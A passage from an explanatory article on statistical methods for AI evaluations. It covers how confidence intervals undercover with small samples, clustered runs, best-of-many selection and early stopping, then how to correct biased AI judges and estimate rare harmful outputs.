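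Two other intervals, a Bayesian one with a uniform prior and the Wilson interval, did well. The Wilson interval includes every candidate rate p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the data. It therefore has some width even when every run has the same result. After 100 runs without a failure, it goes from 0% to 3.7%.

The good result for the Bayesian interval is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulations drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the analysis used as its prior. That guarantees nominal coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues reran the experiments with true accuracies from other distributions while keeping the uniform prior. They report that coverage generally stayed at or above that of the textbook interval, which is a lower standard than 95%.

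The simulations also covered the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are truly bad with the share of bad cases that get flagged. Someone evaluating a monitor for misbehaving agents might well report it. Because F1 isn't a simple average, the textbook formula doesn't apply directly, and many analysts would use the bootstrap instead. The bootstrap intervals were again too narrow.

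### Fifteen to a hundred items

Arawjo tested a much longer list of methods on synthetic and real data, at sample sizes from 15 to 100. The synthetic data covered pass/fail results at 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%, scores between 0 and 1 drawn from 14 distributions, and five-point ratings drawn from 13. For the real data, Arawjo drew small samples from large sets of existing benchmark results and treated each full set's average as the true value. Arawjo repeated each scenario 2,000 times for single scores and 300 times for differences between two systems tested on the same items.

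The table gives average coverage for pass/fail data. Bonett-Price, in the last row, is an interval for paired differences.

| Nominal 95% interval | Synthetic, 15 items | Synthetic, 50 | Synthetic, 100 | Real, 15 items | Real, 50 | Real, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook, single score | 69.1% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 84.9% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Bootstrap, single score | 69.4% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 85.5% | 93.6% | 95.3% |
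| Wilson, single score | 95.6% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Bootstrap, paired difference | 62.9% | 82.8% | 88.6% | 83.0% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Bonett-Price, paired difference | 99.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 96.9% | 96.8% |

In the bootstrap's worst scenario for a single pass rate, its intervals contained the true rate 16.6% of the time. Ten items with a true pass rate of 2% would give about the same coverage. About 82% of such data sets contain no passes, and resampling them produces only failures, so the interval contains only 0% and misses the true rate.

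Arawjo concludes that bootstrap intervals were overconfident in nearly every setting and strongly advises against using them with fewer than 100 items. The main exception was a "smooth" bootstrap, which adds a little noise to each resampled value. Its intervals contained the true value about 96% of the time for paired differences in scores and ratings, but only 88.8% of the time for single scores between 0 and 1 with 15 items.

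The methods ranked in much the same order on real and synthetic results, but at 100 items the bootstrap's coverage was adequate on real results and still well below 95% on synthetic ones. Arawjo's statement that no bootstrap reached 95% for paired pass/fail data even at 100 items is true only of the synthetic results. The choice of scenarios probably explains most of the difference. Seven of the 12 synthetic pass rates are at most 10% or at least 90%, and Arawjo added paired scenarios in which nearly every disagreement favours the same system. Ordinary benchmark results contain fewer such cases.

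Resampling real results tests a method on the data that benchmarks actually produce, including patterns nobody would have thought to simulate. It can't test the method at a failure rate the benchmark doesn't contain, and the "true value" is only the average over a larger, still finite set of questions. Sampling without replacement also makes a method look better than it is as the sample approaches the size of the pool. A score on 80 items drawn this way from 120 has a standard error 42% smaller than a score on 80 fresh items. With synthetic data, the tester can set the true value anywhere, including at the low failure rates that matter for safety, but has to guess the rest of the process that generates the data. For a test of rare misbehaviour, the synthetic columns seem the better guide.

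### Two systems on the same questions

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for comparing two systems on the same questions, which models the correlation between the systems' results. In their simulations, every non-Bayesian method they tested did badly on small data sets, but they did not test Bonett-Price. That method adds one imaginary question to each kind of disagreement (only system A right, only system B right) and then applies a formula based on the normal distribution.

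Arawjo tested the Bonett-Price and Bayesian methods and prefers Bonett-Price, because its lowest coverage in any synthetic scenario was 91.7%, against 89.0% for the Bayesian method. Bonett-Price also wrongly found a difference between equally good systems less often, 1.2% of the time against 2.3%, and ran about 80 times as fast.

These results are weak evidence for a preference. With 300 repetitions, the Monte Carlo error of a coverage near 90% is 1.7 percentage points, and each figure is the lowest of many noisy ones. Both false-alarm rates are already well below the permitted 5%, so the lower one mostly reflects extra caution. The Bayesian method also detected real differences slightly more often (24.4% of the time, versus 20.4%), so a safety evaluator worried about missing a regression might reasonably prefer it. Arawjo's more serious objection is that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond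 about 125 items. This is probably because its software draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data. With more data, fewer candidates fit, so only a handful of them determine the interval.

Arawjo decided against a modified May-Johnson interval that looked best on average. It had 96.2% coverage on synthetic data and was narrower than either alternative, but its coverage fell to 80% in its worst scenario.

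### Comparing many systems at once

Comparing every pair of eight prompts takes 28 comparisons. If they were independent, ordinary 95% intervals would all contain their true differences only 24% of the time. Analysts who compare many systems therefore widen the intervals so that they all contain their true differences with 95% probability.

The bootstrap max-T, a popular method, resamples the data, divides the error in each pairwise difference by that difference's standard error, and records the largest result. It then uses the 95th percentile of those maxima as the multiplier for every interval. In theory it is more precise than simpler corrections because it uses the correlation between comparisons. For pass/fail data, Arawjo found that all of its intervals contained the true differences in 86.4% of synthetic data sets with real differences, but in only 3.3% in the worst scenario. In the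 worst scenario on real benchmark results, the figure was 3.7%.

A procedure designed so that all its intervals contain their true values 95% of the time can have at least one interval that is wrong 97% of the time. This probably happens when the results for a pair of systems barely vary. The pair's estimated standard error is then close to zero, so a multiplier common to all the intervals barely widens that pair's interval.

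The Šidák correction avoids the problem by starting with a sound interval for each pair. For m comparisons, it sets each interval's confidence level to 0.95^(1/m), which is 99.8% for 28 comparisons. With Bonett-Price intervals, it kept average coverage for pass/fail data above 95% at every sample size, and coverage in the worst scenario was above 90%.

Arawjo used results from a small language model that sorted 120 support tickets under eight prompts. The simulation drew 20 tickets at random 5,000 times and treated the results on all 120 as the correct answer. Picking the prompt with the highest score in a draw meant choosing a worse prompt than the best one 43% of the time. Bootstrap intervals with the Šidák correction still got at least one of the 28 differences between pairs of prompts wrong in about 90% of draws, so the correction can't fix an unreliable interval. Bonett-Price intervals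 with the same correction did so in 0.6% of draws, but they almost never detected a difference with so few tickets. They ruled out the worst prompt in 3% of draws with 20 tickets and in 97% with 80.

### Twenty-five scenarios, forty runs each

All of these tests treat items as independent. Agent evaluations often run a few scenarios many times each, which makes clustering the main source of error.

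Take 25 scenarios with 40 runs each, an overall failure rate of 10%, and a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario. This means that 30% of the variance lies between scenarios and 70% within them. For a statement about scenarios of this kind in general, the variance of the average is larger than for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (40 − 1) × 0.3 = 12.7

The 1,000 runs carry as much information as 1,000 / 12.7, or about 79, independent runs. The textbook interval treats all 1,000 as independent, which gives a margin of 1.9 percentage points. The correct margin is √12.7, or 3.56, times larger, about 6.6 points. The textbook interval therefore extends only 1.96 / 3.56 = 0.55 true standard errors on either side of the estimate. A normal distribution has 42% of its probability within that range, so the interval's actual coverage is 42%.

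Running the same 25 scenarios more times adds little information. Forty runs of each scenario give as much information as 79 independent runs, and infinitely many would give as much as 83. The extra runs still narrow the textbook interval, so its coverage drops to 14% at 400 runs per scenario. Dividing the original 1,000 runs among 50 scenarios instead of 25 would nearly double the information, to the equivalent of 149 independent runs.

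The usual repair is a clustered standard error, which Evan Miller recommended for language-model evaluations in 2024. It adds to the ordinary variance a term for how far runs of one scenario stray from the overall average together:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/N²) × Σ (y − ȳ)(y′ − ȳ)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different runs, y and y′, within the same scenario. N is the total number of runs, and ȳ is the overall rate. When every scenario has the same number of runs, this amounts to averaging each scenario and treating the 25 averages as the data.

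With only 25 scenarios, the clustered formula has the same weaknesses as the textbook interval. If the scenario averages followed a bell curve, a multiplier of 1.96 would give about 94% coverage. But if the agent fails in only 4% of such scenarios, 36% of evaluations will include none where it fails, and their clustered intervals will also have zero width. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions and found clustered standard errors inadequate for small data sets. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster had the right coverage at every size, but the simulation again drew the true values from that model's own prior.

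### When the scenarios are the whole question

If the estimand is the failure rate on these 25 scenarios and no others, only the variation between runs counts as error.

| What the 10% describes | Correct 95% margin | Coverage of the textbook interval (±1.9 points) |
|---|---|---|
| These 25 scenarios | ±1.6 points | 98% |
| Scenarios of this kind | ±6.6 points | 42% |

Ye considers the fixed set of problems the right target for a score on a published benchmark, a comparison of two models on the same problems, or an audit of a defined collection such as an item bank. Anyone who repeated the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in difficulty between problems are not sampling noise. If the problems stand in for a wider population of tasks, that population is the right target.

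Safety claims are nearly always about more than the scenarios tested. A developer who puts an agent in 25 mock workplaces wants to know how it will behave in real ones. Even the wide interval relies on the scenarios being roughly a random sample, and scenarios invented by a research team are not. Developers also ask whether a new model fails more often than the old one on the same regression tests, and the fixed-set interval suits that narrower question.

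Ye also looks at targets other than the average, such as the share of problems that a system solves at least half the time. The obvious method calculates this share from each problem's observed rate and bootstraps it. In Ye's simulations, the resulting interval undercovered in 41 of 135 settings, while the intervals with a mathematical guarantee contained the true value in every repetition. The observed rates are noisy, and their errors don't average out in the share. For example, an agent with a 2% failure rate in some scenario has a 45% chance of getting through 40 runs without a failure. When that happens, the obvious method counts the scenario as perfectly safe, and resampling the results can't recover the missing failures.

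Ye shows that the data support only a lower bound on the share of problems that a system can *ever* solve. The same mathematics applies to the share of scenarios in which an agent ever misbehaves. Forty runs of a scenario without misbehavior can't exclude a misbehavior rate of 1%, so an evaluator can put a lower bound on that share but no useful upper bound, however many scenarios showed no misbehavior.

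### Reporting the best of many attempts

Developers usually try many prompts, tools or safety instructions and report the configuration that scored best. If they use the same data to choose the configuration and to score it, the score includes any luck that helped it rank first.

Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a safety instruction, with 200 independent runs of each. None of them has any effect, so the agent's true failure rate is 10% under all 20. The version with the fewest failures will show a failure rate of about 6% on average, and its textbook interval will contain the true rate only about 31% of the time.

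Zhang, Zhou and colleagues propose a remedy called SIREN in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026). The developer finishes the search, freezes a shortlist of configurations, and sets aside items that the search never used. SIREN repeatedly splits these items in two, uses one half to decide how much weight each configuration gets, and scores the weighted shortlist on the other half. The interval comes from a bootstrap that randomly reweights the items and accounts for their effect on both the selection and the score.

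Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on 11 open-weight models, using mathematics and law questions, two automatic prompt-search methods and four search budgets. Reporting the winning prompt's score on reused data gave results 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points too high on average, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference value.

That comparison exaggerates the harm from reusing data. The reference value is the performance of SIREN's selection rule, which picks each configuration with a probability proportional to e raised to its score, where scores run from 0 to 1. Given two configurations with 35% and 30% accuracy, the rule picks the better one only 51% of the time. Because the rule is close to picking at random, a good configuration beats it even without luck. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes estimation errors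 with differences between selection rules.

One of their baselines gives a cleaner figure. It picks the best configuration on one half of the items, scores it on the other half, and averages over repeated splits. Its results were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's score on the same items used to choose it. Even some of that gap may exist because choosing with half the items sometimes picks a worse configuration.

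In a separate simulation, coverage fell to 89.8% when several configurations were nearly tied and the procedure always took the top one. With the softer rule, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%. SIREN's guarantee also applies only to the frozen shortlist, so the interval does not account for the chance that another search would have found different candidates. A developer who intends to deploy one particular configuration can more simply score it once on fresh data. An ordinary interval suited to the sample size is then valid, because the new data was not used to choose the configuration.

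### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

Runs cost money, so an evaluator may keep testing only until the interval is narrow enough. This stopping rule selects data sets for which the interval is too narrow. Suppose the agent fails in 1% of runs and the evaluator checks the textbook interval after 20 runs. There is an 82% chance that the agent has not failed yet, in which case the interval has zero width and the evaluator stops and reports a failure rate of exactly zero. A fixed test of 500 runs would contain no failures only 0.7% of the time.

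*CELEUS* (2026) tests subtler procedures, mainly Cer-Eval, an earlier method that sorts questions into groups as results come in, concentrates on the groups where more data would help, and stops when the interval reaches a chosen width. The proof behind Cer-Eval assumes fixed groups, but its practical version forms them using the same results that go into the interval. In 50 batches of 1,000 simulated evaluations, the nominal 95% interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time at stopping. The researchers built this single synthetic setting to expose the weakness, so the result shows that the failure can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

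The rival intervals missed in 2.1% to 3.0% of cases. They rely on e-processes, which work like a gambler's running winnings. For each candidate error rate, an imaginary gambler bets against that rate as the results arrive, at odds that would be fair if that rate were true. If it is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20. The interval contains every rate whose gambler has not yet done so. The guarantee holds at all times at once, so the evaluator can check the results after every run and stop at any point.

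This freedom requires a lot of data. On three benchmarks, a plain e-process needed a median of 6,889 to 15,336 labelled questions to reach a total width of five percentage points. *CELEUS* cut this to between 3,156 and 5,840 by using a smaller model's predictions for the untested questions and sampling more heavily where those predictions seemed unreliable. An evaluator who fixes the sample size in advance needs at most 1,537 questions for a textbook interval of the same width. With a budget of a few hundred runs, it makes more sense to choose the sample size beforehand and stick to it.

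### Would a larger benchmark solve the problem?

Many benchmarks have thousands of questions, and at that size different methods should give nearly the same intervals. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the textbook formula works well there, but they argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and that the better intervals are just as easy to compute and no worse on large samples. They also point out that large benchmarks often consist of small parts. FrontierMath, for instance, had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

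The objection is right for independent questions with a middling success rate, and Arawjo's results on real data suggest that even 100 questions may be enough. But when failures are rare, coverage depends more on the expected number of failures than on the number of runs. With 10,000 runs and a failure rate of one in 10,000, an evaluator expects one failure, as in the 100-run example, and the textbook interval again has about 63% coverage. Errors from clustering get worse as runs accumulate, unless the number of scenarios grows too.

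Even a big benchmark can rank models unreliably, because an agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks to estimate how well their rankings would carry over to other tasks and scaffolds. It measured this as the share of variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model with a particular scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84.

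Adding tasks would do little to reduce the second kind. If some models suit some scaffolds better than others, that variation shrinks only as the number of scaffolds grows. If it is as large as the lasting differences between models, and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 0.67, however many tasks there are. Using real data, Hardy and colleagues project that infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 where limited scaffold coverage was the main source of uncertainty. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from a Bayesian model fitted to patchy leaderboards, most with only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, but the existence of a ceiling follows from the arithmetic. An interval calculated from the number of tasks alone will keep narrowing as tasks are added, even after reliability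 has almost stopped improving and though a different scaffold might have changed the score.

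## When an AI judge does the scoring

The simulations so far treated every mark as correct. In many safety evaluations, an AI judge assigns the marks because human grading is slow and expensive. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *LLM judges on trial* that such judges tend to favour answers from models of their own family, and can prefer longer answers or a particular style.

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of the harmful replies and 30% of the harmless ones. It correctly flags 0.9 × 5% = 4.5% of all replies and wrongly flags 0.3 × 95% = 28.5%, so the evaluation reports that 33% of replies are harmful. With 1,000 replies, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 36%. With 10,000, it narrows to between 32% and 34%, which is still far from the true rate of 5%.

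If 75% of a chatbot's replies were harmful, the same judge would report the correct rate, because the harmful replies it missed would offset its false alarms. Above 75%, it would report too low a rate. At the low rates typical of safety work, it overstates the harm. This hides progress, even though overstating harm may seem like a safe mistake. If the developer cut the true rate from 5% to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 33% to 30.6%.

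### Working backwards from the judge's error rates

An evaluator who knows how often the judge errs can correct the distortion. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses q₁ for the chance that the judge marks a truly positive item as positive, and q₀ for the chance that it marks a truly negative item as negative. In the paper "positive" means a correct answer, but here it means a harmful reply, so q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. Swapping the two values would change the judge's reported rate of harmful replies from 33% to 13%.

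If θ is the true harmful rate and p is the rate the judge reports, then

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The first term is the harmful replies it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.33 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 5%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the judge must do better than random guessing for the formula to work. If q₀ + q₁ equals 1, the judge flags harmful and harmless replies equally often, and the denominator is zero.

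Nobody knows q₀ and q₁ exactly. Evaluators estimate them by having people label some replies that the judge has also marked, and the errors in those estimates carry over into the result. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of replies that only the judge marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful replies that people labelled. Suppose the judge marks 10,000 replies and people label 200 randomly chosen ones, of which about 190 will be harmless. The estimate of q₀ then has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, and an error that large shifts the corrected harmful rate by 5.3 points. The correct 95% margin is about 10.5 points either way. An analyst who treated the two rates as known would report a margin of 1.5 points, and that "95%"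 interval would contain the true harmful rate only about 22% of the time.

Lee and colleagues tested their interval with this judge at true rates from 0% to 100%, in steps of five points. Each simulated evaluation had 1,000 judged items and 200 human-labelled ones, half of them truly positive, and they repeated each setting 10,000 times. The uncorrected interval had close to zero coverage except at a few true rates. By the arithmetic above, those rates should be around 75%. The corrected interval's coverage stayed close to 95% throughout. However, they gave the judge the same error rates on both sets of items and tested no true rate between 0% and 5%.

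Another test used real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. It treated the human votes as the truth and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Over 100 random splits of the data, the corrected intervals for six chatbots' win rates contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

At that width, an evaluator might do better to ignore the judge and use only the human labels. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge helps, assuming an unlimited supply of judged items. To meet it, a judge that is equally good at spotting harmful and harmless replies must be right about 85% of the time when half the replies are harmful, about 96% when 5% are, and about 99% when 1% are. None of the seven judges they assessed using Chatbot Arena data met the condition at any true rate, although GPT-4.1-mini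 met it on an easier benchmark.

### Measuring the bias directly

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the two error rates and estimates the judge's overall bias. With the same judge and chatbot it works like this:

1. The judge marks 10,000 replies and flags 33% of them.
2. People label another 200 replies, chosen at random, and the judge marks those too. In a typical sample the people find 10 harmful replies and the judge flags 66.
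3. The average human mark minus the average judge mark is (10 − 66)/200, or −28 percentage points.
4. Adding this to the judge's 33% gives a corrected rate of 5%.
5. The variance of the result is the variance of the judge's average over the 10,000 replies plus the variance of the bias estimate from the 200.

The last step sets the width of the interval. Subtracting the bias but keeping the interval from the 10,000 replies would treat the adjusted marks as if people had made them, a mistake that Arawjo warns against. That interval would be too narrow, because the bias estimate rests on only 200 replies and accounts for nearly all of the error.

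A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge's scores count. It takes the average human label and adds the difference between the judge's average on the 10,000 replies and its average on the 200, multiplied by a weight λ. A weight of 1 gives the method above, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The software sets λ to minimise the estimated variance, which gives a weight of about 0.13 for this judge.

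| Method, with 10,000 judged replies and 200 human labels | Average estimate (truth 5%) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | 33% | ±0.9 points |
| Correction from the two error rates | 5% | ±10.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight 1 | 5% | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 5% | ±2.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 5% | ±3.0 points |

A judge that catches 90% of harmful replies adds almost nothing here, because its 10,000 marks are only as informative as about 16 extra human labels. The gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between human and judge marks, which is only 0.08 in this example because false alarms far outnumber the few harmful replies. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using when it is below 0.2. A judge that caught 95% of harmful replies and cleared 99%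 of harmless ones would have a ρ² of 0.78 and make the 200 human labels as informative as about 850. For rare harms, reducing false alarms matters far more than catching the last few harmful replies.

The zero-width interval also returns when harm is rare. If the true rate is 1%, about 13% of random samples of 200 contain no harmful replies. The human average and the estimated correlation with the judge are then zero, so the best weight also comes out as zero. With the standard variance formula, PPI++ gives an estimate of 0% with no margin of error, so its coverage can't exceed 87%.

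Perfect agreement causes a similar problem. If the judge matches people on all 30 labelled items, the correction assumes the judge makes no errors, although by the rule of three it could still disagree with them up to 10% of the time. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled items per group, with one judge error in each direction.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, an open-source library of these methods, and tests it with simulations. In the main simulation, the true rate was 55% and the judge's average was 50%. Each of the 1,000 repetitions had 500 human labels and 1,000 items that only the judge had marked. The correlation between judge and human marks varied from 0.1 to 0.9. The 90% intervals were wider when the correlation was lower, but they reached their nominal coverage at every correlation tested. At a correlation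 of 0.9, they were 33% narrower than intervals from the 500 human labels alone, about as narrow as 1,100 human labels would give.

The case study by Merad and colleagues used R-Judge, a benchmark of 568 conversations between users and AI assistants, with expert labels for whether the assistant's behaviour posed a security risk. The experts marked 52.5% as risky, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked about 65.5%. The researchers hid all but 100 of the expert labels, computed the intervals, and repeated this 1,000 times. The corrected intervals kept their nominal coverage at confidence levels from 55% to 95%, while intervals from the judge's marks alone fell far short. At the 90% level, the corrected intervals were 16% to 20% narrower than intervals from the 100 expert labels alone. Matching that without the judge would have taken 43 to 57 more expert labels.

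This is good evidence that the method can handle a real judge's bias. But both tests used a true rate near 50%, where a judge helps most and the normal approximation works best. They don't show how well the intervals work when only one conversation in a hundred is risky.

### High agreement and false alarms

Researchers often check a judge against human raters, report high agreement, and then analyse the judge's marks as if people had made them. For comparisons between groups, Arawjo tested both this practice and corrected versions of nine standard significance tests, including t-tests, analysis of variance and rank-based tests. In the simulations, the groups did not truly differ, and the judges had various combinations of noise and bias.

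Each test ran on 2,046 scenarios, with 200 repetitions per scenario. The uncorrected tests reported a false difference 15% to 17% of the time on average, and the corrected ones 4.4% to 5.3%, against a target of 5%. The corrected tests' worst scenarios reached 10% to 12.5%, roughly what chance would produce in the highest of 2,046 noisy estimates. On four sets of real judge marks, the corrected tests averaged 4.3% to 5.9% and the uncorrected ones 57% to 97%. Those uncorrected figures are a worst case, because Arawjo had a different judge score each group.

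For rating scales such as one to five, false alarms were most common when the AI judge's agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90 (1 is perfect), a range researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". The false-alarm rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass/fail marks, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a strongly biased judge with an agreement of 0.81 still produced false alarms about 37% of the time.

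This is probably because noise hides bias. Suppose two models deserve the same average rating, the judge favours one of them by 0.3 standard deviations, and each model has 200 rated answers. If the judge's ratings otherwise correlate with human ones at 0.96, an ordinary test will show a false difference about 82% of the time, compared with about 27% if the correlation is only 0.45. The less noisy judge has the same bias, but its ratings are precise enough to make the bias statistically significant, so a high agreement score can't replace the correction.

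### Which replies people label

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the human-labelled replies are a random sample of the replies under evaluation. Evaluators often have good reasons to select them another way, for example by having people label only the replies the judge flagged. In the running example, 13.6% of flagged replies are harmful, so the judge appears to overstate the harmful rate by 86 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's rate of 33% gives a harmful rate of −53%. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but milder selection gives wrong answers that look plausible.

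Arawjo simulated labelling that favoured some items over others. The corrected tests still had average false alarm rates of 4.7% to 6.3%, but the rates in each test's worst scenario ranged from 18% to 59%.

Unequal sampling is fine if the evaluator sets and records each reply's chance of selection, because an analyst can then give more weight to the kinds of reply that people rarely saw. GLIDE has a sampler that sends people more of the cases where the judge is unsure and uses this weighting to correct for the imbalance. On R-Judge, this sampler did about as well as sampling separately within each of the benchmark's five subject areas.

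A related problem arises when the labelled set comes from a different source. For example, an evaluator might reuse an old test set in which half the replies are harmful. If the judge flags 60% of that set, its bias appears to be 10 points. Subtracting 10 points from 33% gives 23%, when the truth is 5%. The correction from error rates gets 5% from the same labels, because it uses only the judge's success rates on harmful and harmless replies, whatever the mix. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that held the true rate at 50% and varied the rate in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Prediction-powered inference became biased, but their own estimator did not.

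That advantage disappears if the old replies were easier or harder to judge than the new ones. If the judge clears 70% of harmless replies in the old set but 75% in the new one, the corrected estimate falls from 5% to −2.9%, which the software reports as zero. If it clears only 65% of the new ones, the estimate rises to 12.9%. The formula magnifies small changes in the judge's accuracy, and the stated interval doesn't account for them. A fresh random sample of the replies under evaluation seems safer whenever the evaluator can get one.

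### A judge that treats two models differently

Safety comparisons can also be misleading if the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose two chatbots both give harmful replies 5% of the time, but the second's writing style leads the judge to correctly mark 75% of its harmless replies as harmless, compared with 70% for the first. The judge would flag 33% of the first chatbot's replies as harmful and about 28% of the second's. With 1,000 replies from each, a standard test would find this difference statistically significant about 64% of the time, and with 10,000 it would nearly always do so. Correcting both scores with the same pair of error rates would widen the false gap from 4.75 points to 7.9. The evaluator needs to correct each chatbot's score separately, using human labels for that chatbot's replies.

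Arawjo demonstrates the problem on 860 real student essays covering four topics. Trained raters had given the topics nearly equal average scores, with no significant difference (p = 0.47). A panel of six AI judges agreed well with the raters (0.66, where 1 is perfect), but it scored one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 too low. A standard test on the panel's scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). Arawjo then ran the corrected test 300 times, each time with a new random choice of 30 human-scored essays per topic. It found a significant difference in 5% of runs, as it should.

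A biased judge can also hide a real improvement. Arawjo simulated a judge that gives longer answers higher scores, and a new prompt that makes answers better but shorter. The true gain was 1.5 points on a 25-point scale. Across 60 simulated data sets, the judge's scores showed an average gain of 0.24, and the corrected estimate averaged 1.46. A developer who trained a chatbot to refuse more briefly could run into the same problem.

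The UK AI Security Institute has a different tool for finding such favouritism. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a Bayesian model, available in the institute's HiBayES software, that explains each score as a sum of effects:

score level = baseline + grader + model + (grader × model)

The grader effect measures how strict a human or AI grader is, the model effect measures how good the model's answers are, and the last term measures whether a particular grader favours a particular model. For ratings from 1 to 10, the sum of these terms places each answer on a continuous scale that the software divides into ten bands. Evaluators can add terms for individual questions and for answer length.

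The statistical model can identify the source of a disagreement, which a single agreement score can't do. In one example, human and AI graders seemed to disagree badly, but most of the disagreement vanished once the analysis adjusted for each grader's overall strictness. But the statistical model doesn't automatically treat the human scores as the standard. Without the grader × model term, the estimated gap between two AI models is a compromise between the human and AI scores. With 200 human scores and 10,000 AI scores, the AI grader would largely determine that estimate. To measure the gap as people see it, an evaluator has to include the term and use the estimate for the human graders.

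Dubois and colleagues used simulated data in all their examples, so they knew the true effects. The examples show that the model can detect effects such as strictness and a preference for long answers, but the researchers didn't repeat the simulations to count how often the 95% intervals contain the true values. This would take little extra work because the simulator is already written.

### When the human labels are wrong

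These corrections adjust the result towards what the human raters would have reported. If raters miss 40% of harmful replies, perhaps because the harm takes expertise to see, they would measure a true rate of 5% as 3%. The corrections then give estimates of that 3% rate, however many labels the evaluator collects.

Careless mistakes don't cancel out either when harm is rare, because nearly all of them are false alarms, like those of the scorer that turned a 1% rate into 2.8%. A majority vote among several independent raters per reply would remove most of these mistakes, at several times the cost, but not errors that all the raters share.

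The simulations by Lee, Merad, Arawjo and their colleagues all treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues list this as a limitation, and Merad and colleagues leave disagreement between experts to future work. Arawjo argues that the method can in principle tolerate noisy raters but didn't simulate them. Dubois and colleagues let human graders differ in strictness, so their model can show that one rater is harsher than the rest, but the model can't detect a harm that every rater misses. To measure how often raters miss harm, a tester would have to give them replies already known to be harmful and count how many they catch.

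## Estimates of rare harmful behaviour, checked by brute-force sampling

Some behaviours are so rare that they are hard to measure even with perfect scoring. By the rule of three, evaluators need about 30,000 runs without a failure to claim a failure rate below one in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a billion messages a day could still fail 100,000 times a day. Researchers have therefore built estimators that can measure small probabilities with far fewer samples. They check these estimators on behaviours that are rare but still common enough to measure by brute force. To do this, they draw an enormous number of ordinary samples and treat the observed rate as the reference answer.

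In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton asked how often a language model would choose one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its next output when given random text from a chosen source. Their models had only one, two or four layers, which made brute-force sampling feasible. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), which uses the same benchmark, reports that the reference values for each source come from 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random inputs.

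### Ten thousand replies to the same request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the idea to harmful replies from chatbots. They put each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to five open-weight models 10,000 times, without adding any tricks to get round the models' safety training. For comparison, they generated one reply per request by always choosing the most likely next token.

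| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, single most likely reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one reply per request would have missed nearly all of this. But the last column counts every request with at least one flagged reply out of 10,000. If an AI judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 on average, those errors alone would put 63% of requests in the column, so it is less reliable than you would expect from the sample size.

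### Importance sampling

The table took almost 16 million replies. Importance sampling needs fewer, because the evaluator draws replies from a "proposal", a modified version of the model that gives harmful replies more often, and then corrects for the modification:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

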